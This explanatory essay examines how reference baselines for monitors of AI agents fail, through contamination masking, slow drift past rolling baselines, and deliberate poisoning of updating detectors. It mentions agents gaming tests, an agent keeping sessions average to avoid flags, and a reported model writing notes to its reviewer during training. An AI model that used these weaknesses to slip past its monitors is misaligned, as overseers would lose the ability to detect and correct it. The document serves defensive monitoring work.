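| 1% | 0.06 | 1.16 | 5.1 | 99% |
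| 5% | 0.30 | 1.65 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 2.06 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 20% | 1.20 | 2.60 | 1.8 | 0.1% |

This is *masking*, in which bad examples in the reference set make similar bad cases look normal. Most of the drop in the score comes from the increase in the standard deviation. At 10% contamination, the shift in the mean alone would lower the score only from 6 to 5.4.

More extreme misbehaviour also inflates the standard deviation more, which limits the score of a typical bad case. As d grows, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible and the score approaches √((1 − e) / e), which is 9.9 at 1% contamination, 4.4 at 5%, and exactly 3 at 10%. So at 10% contamination, a typical bad case never crosses a threshold of 3, however far it lies from normal behaviour. Some bad cases lie far enough beyond the typical one to cross it, but always fewer than half.

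With a single feature, the bad cases still have the highest scores, and a team that reviewed the top of the ranking would find them. With several features, the ranking gets worse too. Suppose there are ten independent features and the bad cases differ from normal ones on just one, again by six standard deviations. With a clean reference set, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC above 0.99. Contamination of 10% inflates the estimated variance of that feature, so large values add less to the distance, and the AUROC falls to about 0.86.

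### Contamination hides its own kind

The other nine features are unaffected. If the bad reference sessions all delete too many files, the fitted spread of deletions grows but the spread of e-mails sent does not, so a session with an extreme number of e-mails stands out as much as before.

Keenan and colleagues found the same pattern with their loss-correlation method, which flags an input if its losses do not rise and fall with those of the trusted examples. They took an image classifier with a backdoor and put some images with a trigger into the trusted set. In some runs it was the trigger they were trying to detect, and in others it belonged to a different attack. They tried both the version that averages the correlations class by class and one that averages them over all trusted images. The table gives the AUROC:

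| Share of trusted images with a trigger | Same trigger, by class | Same trigger, overall | Different trigger, by class | Different trigger, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| 1% | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| 2% | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| 5% | 0.878 | 0.931 | 0.997 | 0.983 |

If the trusted set contains images with the same trigger as a new image, they rely on the same part of the network as the new image, so their losses move together. Images with a different trigger rely on other parts, so having them in the trusted set doesn't hide the new image in this way. *IMPACT* (2026) describes a similar effect in time-series detectors, which learn to treat anomalies as normal when they resemble those already in the training data.

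The fall from 0.997 to 0.878 means that a random triggered image looks more normal than a random clean one about 12% of the time, up from 0.3%. Keenan and colleagues call this graceful degradation and conclude that the method is robust to realistic levels of impurity. That conclusion is generous, given the size of the increase and that they tested only one network and one target attack.

Contamination probably harms the class-by-class version more because the backdoor makes the network assign triggered images to a single class. If the method groups images by the network's predictions, 5% contamination in a trusted set of 2,500 adds 125 triggered images to a class with about 240 clean ones, so roughly a third of that class is contaminated. Peer groups of agents carry the same risk, since a low rate of misconduct across an organisation can be a high rate within one team.

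A contaminated monitor may therefore get an excellent result when an organisation tests it with an invented attack, but it will be weakest at catching the misbehaviour the organisation's agents were already engaged in when the team collected the reference data.

### When a handful of examples is enough

The effect of bad examples on a fitted mean and standard deviation depends on what fraction of the reference data they make up. A nearest-neighbour detector scores a case by its average distance to the k closest reference cases, so it is affected by the number of bad examples rather than their fraction. If k is 5, five close examples of an offence can make the next one look normal, whether the reference set contains a thousand sessions or a million.

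Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, compared 16 existing detectors and two of their own on 47 datasets. In one set-up the reference set was clean. In the other, anomalies were as common in it as in the dataset as a whole. The average AUROC of four of the detectors was:

| Detector | Clean reference set | Contaminated reference set |
|---|---|---|
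| Nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| Local outlier factor (compares a case's local density with its neighbours') | 0.829 | 0.654 |
| Isolation forest (counts the random splits needed to separate a case from the rest) | 0.796 | 0.764 |
| FOCUS (Bershtman and Cohen's best) | 0.859 | 0.800 |

Nearest neighbours beat the isolation forest by 5.5 points on clean data but lost by 2.5 on contaminated data, so a team that chooses its detector from clean benchmarks may choose badly. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the two set-ups also divide the data differently. Two of the weakest detectors did better in the contaminated set-up.

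FOCUS also scores cases by their neighbours, but it gives a reference case less weight the further that case lies from its own neighbours. A lone bad example therefore does little to make similar misbehaviour look normal. This assumes that bad examples are isolated. If an agent repeats the same offence, the examples form a cluster, and each gets nearly full weight because it has close neighbours.

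### Fewer false alarms and fewer detections

A contaminated baseline can be hard to notice because it doesn't usually cause a flood of alerts. Bad reference sessions can keep a new bad session's conformal p-value above the cut-off, as with the peer group of identical agents. They also raise the p-values of normal sessions. If 30 of 999 reference sessions are bad and score higher than any normal one, a normal session's p-value is at least 31 / 1,000, or 3.1%, so a monitor with a 1% cut-off never raises a false alarm.

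Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound:

false alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F)

Here α is the false alarm rate the team wants, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of normal and bad reference cases, and F is the expected share of the bad ones that score no higher than the cut-off. If bad cases tend to score high, F is below 1 − α, and contamination pushes the false alarm rate below its target. The guarantee can fail if bad cases score lower than normal ones, as they might if a dishonest agent deliberately kept every session average. Even then, the false alarm rate rises only slightly. With 10% contamination and F equal to 1, a target of 1% becomes about 1.1%.

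The cost in detections is much larger. Bashari and colleagues tested six sets of images with a target false alarm rate of 1%:

| Contamination | False alarm rate | Detections with a clean reference set, relative to the contaminated one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times as many |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times as many |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times as many |

They trained one detector on data with the same rate of contamination and used it for both reference sets. The last column therefore measures only how much contamination damages the cut-off, not how it affects the score.

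Deleting the highest-scoring reference cases to remove misbehaviour will also remove some normal cases, which raises the false alarm rate. Suppose a team deletes the top 3% of a reference set of 1,000 cases that are all normal, then sets the alarm cut-off at the top 1% of the remaining 970. About ten of the remaining cases and all 30 deleted cases score above that cut-off, so about 4% of normal cases will trigger an alarm instead of the intended 1%. In the image tests with 5% contamination, this kind of trimming raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%, even though Bashari and colleagues gave the method the true contamination rate.

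Their own remedy is to have people check the 50 highest-scoring reference cases and delete only those that really are bad. At 5% contamination, this produced 1.79 times as many detections as leaving the reference set uncleaned, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. They also tried using the 50 checks on a random sample to build a small clean reference set, but this caught nothing because with at most 50 cases the p-value cannot fall below about 2%, which is too high to raise an alarm.

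The selective check assumes that the detector ranks misbehaviour near the top and that reviewers recognise it. More contamination weakens the first assumption, since the detector has learned from the same data. For AI agents, the second assumption may be harder to meet. As a reviewer, the judge model that labelled copying as the official repair routine would have left it in the reference set.

### Fitting the baseline to the majority

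An older statistical remedy for masking is to estimate the mean and covariance in a way that a minority of cases cannot distort much. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) reviews one such method, introduced in 1984. The method searches for the h cases out of n that are most tightly clustered, meaning that their covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It then uses the mean and covariance of those cases, scaling the covariance up because they are less spread out than normal cases as a whole.

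Trying every possible subset would take far too long. The usual algorithm starts from a small random sample, fits a mean and covariance to it, keeps the h cases closest to that fit, then refits to those cases and repeats. Each repetition makes the cloud tighter or leaves it unchanged. The algorithm runs from many random starts and keeps the tightest cloud it finds, which may not be the tightest possible.

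Hubert and colleagues illustrate masking with two chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance shows three mild outliers, while the robust version clearly shows eight. With all 13 measurements, seven wines stand out in the robust analysis and none of them in the ordinary one. In the one-feature example with d = 6 and 10% contamination, fitting only the tightest 75% of cases brings a typical bad case's score back up from 2.6 to about 5.2.

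Setting h to about half of the cases protects against contamination of almost 50%, and setting it to three-quarters protects against almost 25%. A lower h makes the estimates less precise. With two features and h at half, the variance estimates are only 6% as efficient as ordinary ones, so on clean data a team would need about 17 times as many cases for the same accuracy. With h at three-quarters, they are 26% as efficient. A second pass, which readmits every case close enough to the robust centre, raises the efficiency with h at half to 45.5%.

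Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five cases per feature. Naagarajan and Streif's monitor uses 4,096 activations, so following that recommendation would take over 20,000 sessions, although a modified version of the method exists for smaller samples. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied the robust distance to the observations of an agent trained by trial and error, with a separate baseline for each action the agent could choose.

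All of this assumes that most cases are normal and that the normal ones form a single tight cluster. If a tenth of an organisation's sessions are data migrations, the method may exclude them as readily as it would exclude thefts. If most agents share a fault, the tightest cluster will include it, and the method will treat it as normal.

### Letting slices of the past vote

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, relied on timing instead. They worked with detectors that read the content of network traffic, and they reasoned that any particular attack occupies only a short part of a long recording. Their procedure was:

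1. Divide 300 hours of traffic into 100 slices of three hours and train a small model on each.
2. Have every small model judge every packet in the next 100 hours of traffic.
3. Remove the packets that more than a chosen share of the models call abnormal.
4. Train the final detector on what remains.

If an attack occurs in six of the 100 slices, the six models trained on those slices may classify it as normal. The other 94 flag it, so the vote keeps it out of the final baseline.

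One study tested two detectors, Anagram and Payl, on traffic to three servers. Anagram at first caught none of the attack packets, because its baseline data already contained the same attacks. After the data was cleaned, it caught all of them. Cleaning also raised Payl's detection rate from 0% to 77% on one server, from 40% to 61% on another, and from 64% to 87% on the third.

Along with this gain, Anagram's false alarm rate on one server rose from 0.01% to 0.34%. That is over 2,000 false alarms in 656,000 packets, compared with 70 real attack packets. Voting also removes legitimate traffic that is rare or brief. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending flagged packets to a slower, heavily instrumented copy of the server, which would check them without human help.

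They then broke their own assumption by placing one attack packet in every slice and in the data for the final model. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. To fix this, they had the servers share models of the traffic each had rejected. When one server's baseline was contaminated but the other two had filtered out the attack, comparison with the other two's models of rejected traffic restored detection to 100%. The faster comparison method took under half a minute but more than doubled the false alarm rate on two servers and nearly doubled it on the third. The slower method took 11 to 33 minutes and did not raise the false alarm rate.

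For AI agents, voting across time slices should help with a brief incident, such as a weekend when an intruder controlled one account. It would do little about a fault in the model's weights, because that fault is present in every slice. Comparing sites won't help with such a fault either if they all run the same model.

### Guessing which examples are bad

A monitor can also try to identify the bad examples while it learns. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that gives a neural network one training objective for normal cases and an opposite one for bad cases. The team supplies a guess at the contamination rate, say 10%. In each round, the algorithm ranks the reference cases by how much better they fit the bad objective than the normal one, labels the top 10% as bad, and updates the network using the objective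 that matches each label. The network can thus use the suspected cases to learn where normal behaviour ends. The monitor judges new cases using only the normal objective, since future misbehaviour may differ from past misbehaviour.

With 10% contamination in a set of small photographs, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.913 when the researchers ignored the contamination. Removing suspected cases raised it to 0.935, and latent outlier exposure raised it to 0.949. On pictures of clothing, the AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.850 when they ignored the contamination. Removing suspected cases raised it to 0.891, and latent outlier exposure raised it to 0.929.

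On the photographs, misjudging the contamination rate by five percentage points lowered the AUROC by at most 1.4 points. Misjudging individual cases can do more damage, because the network then learns to treat normal behaviour as bad. On surveillance video with 20% contamination, the method scored 0.596, compared with 0.760 for ignoring the contamination. A softer version, which treats each suspected case as half normal and half bad, scored 0.792. Both versions depend on the network ranking the bad cases roughly correctly from early on, which masking makes less likely.

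Security teams seldom know the contamination rate. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) consider it practically impossible to estimate accurately where conditions keep changing. Their method doesn't need the rate. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each case and then tries to reconstruct it, and record how closely each reconstruction matches the original during the first rounds of training. For bad cases, this match tends to change in unusual ways from round to round, so the method deletes every case whose pattern of change resembles few others. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, this improved accuracy by an average of 7.3%, and at best it removed all the contamination.

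Removing anomalies from the training data works only if bad cases are rare. Masakuna and colleagues accept that some unusual cases may carry useful information, but they treat all anomalies in the training data as harmful noise. An organisation that cleaned its agent logs this way could lose its only example of a yearly data migration while keeping hundreds of examples of a common shortcut.

### Treating every rare reason as suspect

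ARC's proposal treats an explanation as potentially bad if enough of the trusted behaviour can be explained without it, rather than trying to find the bad examples. The team first chooses a number ε that it believes is larger than the total share of trusted behaviour with a bad cause. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour might then be the complete set of good reasons. The monitor accepts a new case only if every such set explains it.

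Suppose the diamond in ARC's vault appears safe in the trusted cases for four separate reasons, and ε is 0.5%:

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Explained by the other reasons | New case with this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | 3% | Passes |
| A lock stops the robber | 2.6% | 97.4% | Passes |
| An alarm scares the robber away | 0.3% | 99.7% | Flagged |
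| The robber tampers with the camera | 0.1% | 99.9% | Flagged |

Without the lock, the remaining reasons explain only 97.4% of the trusted cases, below the required 99.5%, so every acceptable set includes the lock. An acceptable set can omit either the alarm or the tampering, so the monitor flags both. When reasons are separate like this, the rule amounts to flagging every case whose reason accounts for at most ε of the trusted behaviour. If the bad reasons together account for at most ε, the monitor flags all of them.

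Contamination thus leads to false alarms rather than missed detections. If the trusted set might contain 5% misbehaviour, ε has to be at least 5%, and the monitor also flags the diamonds that the lock saved. In an extreme example from ARC, the diamond appears safe for a billion equally common reasons and ε is one in a billion. Any single reason can be left out, so the monitor may flag every case, including ones just like those in the trusted set. With only 1,000 equally common reasons, an ε of 0.1% has the same effect.

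ARC considers these false alarms manageable. The team could make ε smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or ask the AI for a range of plans that succeed for the usual mixture of reasons. The rule also needs a limit on what counts as a reason. If "every trusted case except those resembling this one" counted as one, the monitor could always find an acceptable set of reasons that leaves the new case unexplained, so it would flag everything. ARC therefore wants reasons that work more like the terms of a sum.

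## Should the baseline move when behaviour changes?

Even a clean reference set goes out of date when the agents get a new tool, the developer replaces the model, or another department starts using the service. A fixed baseline then produces false alarms, while a rolling one soon accepts the new behaviour as normal, whether it is harmless, like using new accounting software, or harmful, like skipping tests.

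Suppose agents run 10,000 sessions a day and a monitor with a fixed baseline wrongly flags 1% of them, or 100 a day. A new search tool arrives, 30% of sessions use it, and the monitor wrongly flags half of those. Reviewers now face 1,570 false flags a day. Leong (2026) measured a milder version of this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. That monitor compared the latest scores from a safety classifier, which rates how harmful prompts are, with a frozen set of earlier scores. On more varied traffic, like that of a real service, its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless Leong recalibrated it on representative data. The test covered only one classifier and 3,768 prompts.

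### Training data or last week's traffic?

Cloud companies that sell monitoring for deployed machine-learning models describe both kinds of baseline in their manuals. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* distinguishes *training-serving skew*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, from *inference drift*, a change over time in the data it receives. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends the first comparison for its own service, describing the training data in *Create a Baseline* as "usually a good baseline dataset".

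The two comparisons can disagree completely. Suppose a model handles customer requests, and the monitor measures the largest change in any topic's share of the total, one of the distances Google offers. The alert threshold is 0.3, the default in the older version of Google's service. In each row below, refunds are the topic whose share changes most:

| Refunds in training data | Refunds a week ago | Refunds today | Distance from training data | Distance from a week ago |
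|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.35 (alert) | 0 |
| 30% | 10% | 45% | 0.15 | 0.35 (alert) |
| 10% | 43% | 50% | 0.40 (alert) | 0.07 |

In the first row, the model has been doing unfamiliar work for at least a week, but a comparison with recent traffic does not reveal it. In the second, refund requests have surged within a week, but today's share is still fairly close to the share in the training data. In the third, the share has been rising by one percentage point a day, too slowly for the weekly comparison to raise an alert.

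The interval between the two sets of data also matters. An example in Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring* compares the last 24 hours with the same 24 hours a week earlier, so the difference between a Sunday and a Monday doesn't trigger an alert. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* uses the previous 24 hours instead. With that baseline, the steady rise in the third row would produce a distance of only 0.01.

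"Drift detection" does not always use a moving baseline. The older version of Google's monitoring service calculates the baseline when a user sets up a monitoring job, and recalculates it only if the user updates the training dataset. The newer version, still in preview, can move the baseline window along with the data.

These products also have limited use for AI agents. Google's newer version supports only models that work on tables of data, AWS's *Data quality* describes a similar restriction, and AWS has closed its service to new customers. A team could convert agent logs into a table with columns such as the number of tool calls, but it would have no obvious training data to compare the logs with, because a language model learns mostly from text that looks nothing like an agent's session log. The nearest equivalent is a trusted set of sessions from before deployment.

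### How slowly can behaviour change without raising an alarm?

Many rolling baselines are weighted averages that move part of the way towards each new value. If b is the baseline, x is today's value and a is the fraction of the distance it moves, then

new b = b + a(x − b)

Suppose x rises by s every day, and let g be the gap between today's value and the baseline before the update. The update closes a fraction a of the gap, and tomorrow's rise adds s:

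tomorrow's g = (1 − a)g + s

The gap stops growing when the update removes as much as the rise adds, so that ag = s. It therefore settles at

g = s / a

With a = 0.1 and a threshold of three standard deviations, the monitor misses any steady rise of less than 0.3 deviations a day. Over a 30-day month, that can add up to almost 9 deviations. The table shows a rise of 0.25 a day, measured against this rolling baseline and against a fixed one:

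| Day | Gap from the rolling baseline | Gap from the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 7.5 |

The fixed baseline raises an alarm on day 13, while the gap from the rolling baseline never exceeds 2.5.

Real values also vary randomly from day to day, so some days would cross the threshold. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 0.25 a day would trigger an alarm on nearly a third of days once the gap has settled, while a rise of 0.1 a day would trigger one on only about one day in 40. A reviewer could easily dismiss those isolated alarms, even though behaviour would move by more than 36 standard deviations in a year.

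The problem gets worse if the monitor also recalculates the standard deviation from the same weighted history. A steady rise adds s²(1 − a)/a² to the variance, so its score settles below 1/√(1 − a), which is about 1.05 when a is 0.1. This is another form of masking, because the score settles far below 3 however steep the rise is.

A slower baseline detects slower trends but takes longer to accept legitimate changes. Suppose a harmless software update makes behaviour jump by six deviations and stay there. With a = 0.1, the monitor raises false alarms for seven days. With a = 0.01, it would catch any steady rise of more than 0.03 deviations a day, but the update would cause 69 days of false alarms. With the faster baseline, a harmful jump of the same size would also trigger alarms for only seven days, after which the monitor would treat the new behaviour as normal even if nobody had investigated.

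Amazon offers this choice as a setting in CloudWatch, which monitors measurements such as the load on a computer's processor. The service bases its expected range on up to two weeks of past data, according to AWS's *Using CloudWatch outlier detection*. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* describes a control for how quickly that range adapts, and notes that a faster setting makes the service more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. AWS warns that after a sudden change, the range can take several hours to catch up, with false alarms in the meantime.

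A team can run a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes alongside a fixed one to show how far behaviour has moved in total. In the example, someone would have to decide on day 13 whether the rise was legitimate. If it was, they could start a new fixed baseline from that date and keep the old one for comparison.

### How far can bad data drag the baseline?

Behaviour may also change because someone wants the baseline to move. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far a person could shift an updating detector by feeding it bad data. Their detector accepts any new case within a fixed radius of a centre, which is an average of past cases. Each accepted case moves the centre 1/n of the way towards itself, where n is the size of the detector's memory.

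An accepted case is at most one radius from the centre, so a bad one can move the centre by at most 1/n of a radius. Honest cases pull it back. Once the centre has moved D radii from its original position, the average honest case pulls it back by D/n. If a share v of the data is bad, the two effects balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

D = v / (1 − v)

With 5% bad data, the limit is 0.053 radii, however long the attempt lasts. With 20% it is 0.25, and with 50% it is a full radius.

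Kloft and Laskov applied this limit to 20 kinds of attack on web servers. Using real web traffic to set the detector's centre and radius, they found the attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. By their formula, an attacker would have to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack, to make the detector accept the attack. When they simulated one attack for which the formula gave 15.2%, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

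The result holds only if honest data keeps arriving. If all the new data is bad, there is no such limit, and n bad cases can move the centre by a full radius. A detector that keeps all its past data is harder to move, because each new case counts for less. Shifting its centre by one radius takes at least 1.7 times as many bad cases as there were original reference cases. But it also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change.

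The simple limit also assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest cases. As the centre moves, some of them fall outside the radius and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend monitoring the false alarm rate and, if it exceeds a set limit, stopping the updates and restoring a saved baseline. They suggest holding new data back, for instance for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate, and only then letting the detector learn from the data. With 5% bad data and a false alarm limit of 0.5%, the maximum expected shift rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

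For AI agents, this safeguard would also stop the updates whenever a legitimate new tool caused false alarms, so a person would still have to work out the cause. The formula offers no protection against a fault in the model itself. An outsider might control 5% of an organisation's sessions, but a fault that affects every session raises v to 100%, and v / (1 − v) then has no upper limit.

### When the developer replaces the model

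A new model version can change behaviour in every session at once, and a short period of training can be enough to alter a model's habits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It was also adding disclaimers and caveats to earn a reward that Anthropic had intended to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier copy that had not learned these habits.

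This happened during training, before customers had the model, but a hosted service can also replace a model with a version that has had much more training. With a rolling baseline, the notes to the reviewer would gradually count as normal. A fixed baseline from the earlier version could reveal them if the monitor's features included the content of code comments.

Fixed baselines for activation monitors are especially sensitive to such updates because small changes add up. Suppose a monitor measures 4,096 independent activations that follow bell curves, combines them into a Mahalanobis distance, and has a false alarm rate of 1%. An update then shifts the average of every activation by the same fraction of its standard deviation:

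| Shift in each activation | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | about 3% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | about 30% |
| 0.3 standard deviations | about 94% |

A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in one activation is hardly noticeable, but the same shift in all of them makes the monitor flag nearly every session.

A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing after an update. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detects toxic comments from a language model's *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent each comment. They simulated model updates by adding noise to the embeddings or rotating them, without changing the classifier. Its AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. But its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes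 with confidence above 80%. A team that tracked average confidence might not have noticed that the classifier had stopped working.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute this collapse to tiny changes, of about 2% of an embedding's length or one degree of rotation. But their formula for random noise implies a much larger change. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 dimensions, so the noise has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. That is 60% of the embedding's length, enough to turn it by about 31 degrees. The experiment shows that a large disturbance can break a classifier without much effect on its confidence, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary update would do the same. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways.

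One recommendation is to retrain monitoring classifiers with every model update. Google's newer monitoring service similarly ties each monitor to one version of a model. But a baseline built from the new version's sessions includes whatever that version does wrong. Before switching, a team could give the old and new versions the same tasks and have people examine the differences, though this would not reveal faults that the versions share.

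### Testing a whole batch

Some changes are visible only across many sessions. Suppose agents normally disable a failing test in 1% of sessions, and after an update they do so in 2%. No single session looks stranger than before. But at the old rate, a batch of 10,000 sessions would contain about 100 such cases, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a count of 200 is ten standard deviations too high. In a batch of 100 sessions, a rise from one case to two could easily be chance.

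A *two-sample test* asks whether two batches are likely to have come from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, works out what share of each batch lies at or below every possible value, then takes the largest difference between these shares:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_reference(x)|

F_new(x) and F_reference(x) are the shares of new and reference sessions with values at or below x. If half of the reference sessions but only a fifth of the new ones open ten files or fewer, D is at least 0.3.

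Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on small images. They altered some or all of the new images, for example by rotating them, adding noise or removing part of one class. The best approach reduced each image to the probabilities that an existing classifier assigned to its classes. It then ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's probability and corrected for the number of tests. The table shows how often it detected a change:

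| Share of new images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

When only a tenth of the images had changed, the test missed the change about a third of the time even with 10,000 images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detecting individual outliers may work better in such cases. Misbehaviour is often much rarer than one session in ten, so a batch test complements a monitor that checks single sessions but cannot replace it.

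Batch tests also detect harmless differences. In one experiment, the reference batch showed objects from one range of angles and the new batch from another. The test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. Rabanser and colleagues even found a difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training images leaned slightly to the right. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, they trained a second classifier to separate old images from new ones and picked out the images it most confidently classified as new. They then checked the original model's answers on these images against the correct labels. Someone still had to label these images, but there were far fewer of them than in the whole batch.

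Leong's monitor applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a moving batch of the latest 100 or 200 scores. In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs with four safety classifiers, it raised an alarm after the change and none on matching unchanged traffic. With batches of 100, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The delay depended on the classifier and the kind of change. With the classifier Llama Guard, it averaged 94 prompts for text that mixed languages and 28 for prompts with computer-generated suffixes designed to defeat safeguards. With DeBERTa, the averages were 32 and 37.

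The changes in this experiment were much starker than most drift. Leong's reference prompts were harmless, while the new ones were mostly harmful, so the monitor mainly had to detect a sudden increase in harmful requests. The results do not show how well it would detect a gradual decline in a classifier's accuracy.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) extends batch tests to activation monitors by comparing a model's internal activations on a batch of prompts with those from a reference batch. The method is intended to detect *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, when an attacker tries many variations and ordinary traffic greatly outnumbers them. On a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the activation features that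 differ between the batches, giving reviewers a starting point for investigation.

The method needs a reference batch without attacks, so last week's traffic is a risky choice. If 2% of prompts were attacks last week and 2% are attacks this week, comparing the two weeks shows no increase. A fixed reference that had been checked for attacks would still reveal them, but it would also reveal every harmless change in traffic since the reference was collected.

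### Can a monitor adapt to new tasks without accepting new errors?

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor meant to separate acceptable changes from harmful ones automatically. It adapts when the mix of inputs changes slightly, and raises an alarm when the model's errors change in a way the new mix cannot explain.

Their example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, who are already well represented in the data, the monitor should adapt. If the patients become much older than those in the original data, the monitor should raise an alarm because the model has little data on such patients. It should also raise an alarm if a new infection makes children much sicker than the model predicts, even though the patients' ages have not changed.

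The method calculates a conformal p-value for each new case, based on how far the model's prediction was from the true outcome. While nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor places imaginary bets against this even spread. One possible bet multiplies its money by

1 − (p − 0.5)

so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, while a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If p-values really are spread evenly, the bets make no profit on average. But twelve cases in a row with a p-value of 0.02 would multiply the money by more than 100. The chance that it ever grows a hundredfold without a real change is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs. By contrast, a test with a 1% false alarm rate each day will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a few years.

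To adapt to a different mix of inputs, the method gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones. If the share of young patients doubles, young patients in the reference data count for more. The method then treats the model's errors on young patients as suspicious only if they are unusual for young patients.

These weights can be hard to estimate for language models. Leong used a related method that trains a simple classifier to distinguish reference prompts from new ones, then uses its output to set the weights. For three of the four safety classifiers, the embeddings had so many dimensions that this simple classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Every reference prompt then received the same minimum weight, so the method did not adapt at all, and it gave no warning of this. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions improved the results on the one kind of change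 that Leong retested.

*WATCH* also requires the true outcome of each case. A hospital eventually learns which patients developed sepsis, but an organisation may never learn which agent sessions involved misconduct unless someone investigates them. If a reviewer wrongly labels misconduct as acceptable, the monitor cannot detect the error.

### How reviewers move the baseline

People can change what a monitor treats as normal even if its software never updates itself. For example, AWS CloudWatch lets users exclude chosen periods from the data that defines normal, so that unusual events such as software deployments do not distort it. However, later deployments may then trigger alarms, and staff may get used to ignoring alarms at those times.

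Another way to update the baseline is to retrain the monitor on every session it did not flag. This keeps the misbehaviour it missed in the baseline. Like trimming the reference set, it also raises the false alarm rate, which climbs with each round. Suppose honest sessions follow a bell curve and the monitor flags anything more than two standard deviations from the average. It then flags 4.6% of honest sessions. If the team discards the flagged sessions and recalculates the standard deviation, the baseline narrows and the monitor flags 7.9% of honest sessions. After another round it flags 10%. The extra false alarms give reviewers a reason to raise the threshold or dismiss flags more quickly.

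Returning dismissed flags to the baseline avoids this narrowing, but every wrong dismissal adds misconduct to what the monitor treats as normal. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 flags, 20 of them real, and wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real ones. The baseline then contains five more examples of misconduct, which can be enough to cause errors in a nearest-neighbour detector if they are similar.

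When 98% of flags are false, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 98% of the time. Each dismissal without visible consequences also makes the next one easier to justify. This is *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier ones appeared to do no harm.

Anthropic's August 2026 account contains a related example. The company trains its models partly in *reinforcement learning environments*, which are automatically scored tasks. Some have flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. Anthropic uses automated reviews to look for these flaws, and people decide what to do about the flagged environments. By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than this process could vet them.

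In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During this freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and incorrect settings. It put them back only after they were fixed.

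These were automated reviews that looked for known kinds of flaw, not anomaly detectors with a statistical baseline. Anthropic does not report how many correct flags the reviewers dismissed or why, so the 10% does not measure their error rate. Heavy workloads may explain the mistakes just as well as growing tolerance. But an anomaly monitor that depends on people to judge its flags can be affected by the same kind of error. If dismissed cases go back into its baseline, the error also affects future flags.

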